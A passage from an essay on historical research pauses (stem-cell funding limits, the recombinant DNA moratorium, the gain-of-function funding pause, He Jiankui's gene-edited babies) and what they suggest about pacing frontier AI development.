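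Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found no significant loss overall. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published up to 2010 and compared each country's share with its share of related fields. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because only 42 of these papers appeared in the first five years after Thomson's discovery. Even a steep early fall would barely change the total.

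| Where the authors worked | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| 34 countries with flexible rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| 10 countries with restrictive rules | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The countries that lost ground over the decade were the restrictive ones, including Germany, Japan and France. Restrictive countries typically made research on human embryonic stem cells illegal, whereas the United States only withheld one source of funding. The table can't separate the effect of those laws from the effect of public attitudes, but it suggests that a ban holds researchers back far more than a funding limit does.

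Countries with flexible rules gained the most. Britain, Israel and several Asian countries increased their support for the research, and scientists in China, India and Brazil told an interviewer that American reluctance gave them an opportunity. This fits Belrose's prediction that governments outside a pause would invest in the hope of getting ahead. However, the United States still published the most papers, and Britain came second with 8%.

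Bush's policy kept federal money out of research on new cell lines until President Obama reversed it in 2009. Vakili and colleagues report that Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, also found a small relative decline in American work on creating new lines, which the policy targeted. But private donors, state governments and foreign laboratories kept that work going, so people who wanted it to stop altogether did not get what they wanted.

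### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. One early experiment joined monkey virus DNA to bacterial genes, and scientists worried about what such combinations might do outside the laboratory. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked other researchers to put off two types of experiment until the hazards had been evaluated.

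Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". It lasted about seven months, until some 150 scientists from several countries met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on guidelines that allowed the research to resume. The moratorium therefore achieved its aim of gaining time to assess the risks and agree on precautions.

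Conditions for the delay were unusually favourable. The people asking for it were among those with the most to lose, including Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, whose work on joining DNA the letter cites. Few laboratories could yet do the experiments, and a biologist who put off the two restricted types of experiment still had plenty of other work. The letter also tied the delay to an international conference, so nobody had to give up the research indefinitely.

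Breaking the moratorium would have brought little reward. Academic scientists benefit from an experiment mainly by publishing it, and publication would have exposed the breach. No company was yet selling products based on the technique. Nobody inspected laboratories, so "universally observed" means only that no breach came to light.

Influenza researchers tried a similar pause in 2012, after two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, describes how 39 scientists, including the leaders of both teams, agreed to stop such work for 60 days. The pause lasted a year. Several months before it ended, three of the leading researchers called for work to resume because some countries had met the conditions for resuming and others were close. As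 with Anthropic's delay of its next model, the people who had paused their work decided when to resume it.

The two pauses show that a small group of leaders can stop for months if nearly everyone who could do the work agrees. They don't test the main objection to pacing, which is that rivals will use the time to get ahead, because there is no sign that any rival did.

### The pause in funding for risky virus research

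In 2014 US federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples and found forgotten vials of smallpox. That October the government stopped releasing new money for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. People often call such experiments gain-of-function research, although the term covers any change that gives an organism a new ability.

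The aim of the pause in funding for gain-of-function research was to weigh the risks and benefits and then adopt a permanent policy. The U.S. Government (2014) expected this to take less than a year when it announced the pause. It took more than three, and the pause ended only in December 2017, when the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, issued its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017).

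The pause had gaps even among federally funded projects. Officials stopped work under contracts but only asked researchers with existing grants to pause (U.S. Government, 2014). The head of a funding agency could also exempt urgent research. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that the pause affected 21 projects. Ten of them later received exemptions, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*, which relays a New York Times interview with the NIH's director.

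The government could only encourage scientists without federal money to join the halt because, as Epstein explains, the executive branch can't regulate privately funded research unless Congress has authorized it. It is unclear whether private or foreign laboratories took up any of the halted experiments, so this case is better evidence of the limits of a funding rule than of how followers respond.

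The rule's reach also depended on how officials interpreted it. The NIH was funding research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, where scientists combined parts of different bat coronaviruses and tested the resulting viruses in mice with a human receptor. The NIH decided that the pause did not cover this project, but required the researchers to stop and report back if a modified virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original. That decision became controversial after COVID-19 emerged in Wuhan. Epstein finds no definitive evidence on whether the pandemic began in a laboratory. The NIH says the viruses in this project were too genetically different to have produced the one that causes COVID-19.

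The permanent policy may also have missed a lot of research. The health department reviewed only four proposals under it between 2017 and 2024, but in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might create the kind of pathogen the policy covers. Epstein thinks that either the respondents misunderstood the definition or most of the research escapes review.

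In May 2025 President Trump signed an order that seeks to manage risky research, including research without federal funding, according to George Mason University's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research, Executive Order 14292* (2025). The government had first asked researchers without federal funding to pause voluntarily more than ten years earlier. The order also gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace a review policy that was about to take effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

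The pause led to the promised policy. It is much harder to say whether the pause made a dangerous accident less likely, because about half the affected projects received exemptions and nobody could stop researchers it didn't cover.

### The births of gene-edited babies in China

Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting person can pass on to their children. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to use the technique to start a pregnancy until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. This norm applied to scientists everywhere, but the organisers could not enforce it.

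On 26 November 2018 He Jiankui, a biologist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He said he wanted to protect them from HIV, which their father had. A third baby followed. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, chaired the committee organising that year's summit. Baltimore called the work irresponsible and "a failure of self-regulation", according to Times Higher Education's *Researcher behind ‘gene-edited babies’ given prison sentence*.

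The norm failed to prevent such births until the conditions were met. But other scientists did not rush to congratulate He or claim the same achievement, and the Chinese government punished him. Raposo reports in *What does the future hold for gene editing in China?* that a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. Two collaborators were also convicted.

The prosecutors had to use a law written for something else. Li (2026), in *The Criminal Law Regulatory Logic and Future Pathways of Gene Editing Technology*, explains that China had relied mainly on administrative rules and ethical guidelines. Breaking them was not in itself a crime, so the court convicted He of illegal medical practice, a result that The Hastings Center's *Chinese scientist He Jiankui* calls "ridiculous". China later made it a crime to implant a gene-edited human embryo, according to Sixth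 Tone's *Can China’s New Criminal Law Deter the Next He Jiankui?*

Some countries already had such laws. The Progress Educational Trust notes that an Australian researcher could have faced 15 years in prison. No one can say whether a similar law would have deterred He, but he would at least have known he risked a long sentence.

The scandal did not produce a permanent worldwide ban. While He Jiankui was on his way to prison, an international scientific committee was drawing up a route to the clinical use of heritable editing, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Reactions to Jail Sentences for “CRISPR Babies” Scientists, and What Comes Next*. The Center, which campaigns against the practice, was alarmed. But a norm of waiting, rather than giving up, always leaves room for disagreement about when the wait should end, and pacing AI development has the same difficulty.

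### What carries over to AI

Frontier AI, like recombinant DNA research in 1974, has only a few leaders, and many of them say they are worried. The moratorium suggests that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could stop for seven months if they all wanted to. But AI companies have customers they could lose to a rival, which Boyer and Cohen did not, so a pause among them needs better verification than a letter in a scientific journal provides.

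How much harm one defector does depends on what the limit is meant to achieve. A single researcher was enough to defeat a norm meant to prevent any gene-edited births, and a single developer could defeat a slowdown meant to delay the first dangerous AI anywhere. A slowdown meant to gain time for safety research is less vulnerable to a single defector. If one laboratory had ignored the 1974 letter, the others could still have met at Asilomar and agreed on precautions.

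Followers could imitate leaders quickly in stem-cell research, as they can in AI. Under Bush's policy, foreign scientists could still build on papers that Americans had already published. The study by Furman and colleagues found no significant change in stem-cell research relative to RNA interference apart from the American shortfall, so foreign scientists don't seem to have slowed down along with the Americans. On this point, the case for pacing is stronger in AI, because followers need new models to distil and a slowdown reduces the supply.

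AI leaders have much less time to recover from a slowdown than American stem-cell researchers had. American stem-cell research ran at less than half its expected level for three years, and the United States still kept first place. If an AI leader six months ahead slowed by 59%, a follower in the catch-up model would draw level after about 20 months if *a* is 0.5, and after about ten months if *a* is 1. The comparison is loose because citations to papers don't measure capability. Still, a country with many strong universities can withstand three bad years in one field more easily than a company can in a race measured in months.

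The two American funding rules are a poor model for a pacing law because they worked by withholding grants, whereas private investors and customers pay for frontier AI. A pacing law would have to restrict what companies do with their own money, as the restrictive countries did with stem cells. Those countries' experience suggests that such a law can slow the developers it covers, and that researchers elsewhere will do more of the work.

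Secrecy makes AI harder to supervise than any of these fields. Furman and colleagues could measure the effect of Bush's policy because scientists publish their results and cite one another. An AI company can keep a model secret and still profit from it. Biology has this problem too. The world learned of He Jiankui's experiment only after the twins were born.

He Jiankui needed only a small team, an inexpensive technique and willing parents. Training a frontier model takes very many advanced chips, which governments can count and partly withhold through export controls. This makes a lone defector much less likely in frontier AI than in genome editing. But controlling chips will become less effective as methods improve, and it doesn't stop people from modifying open-weight models.
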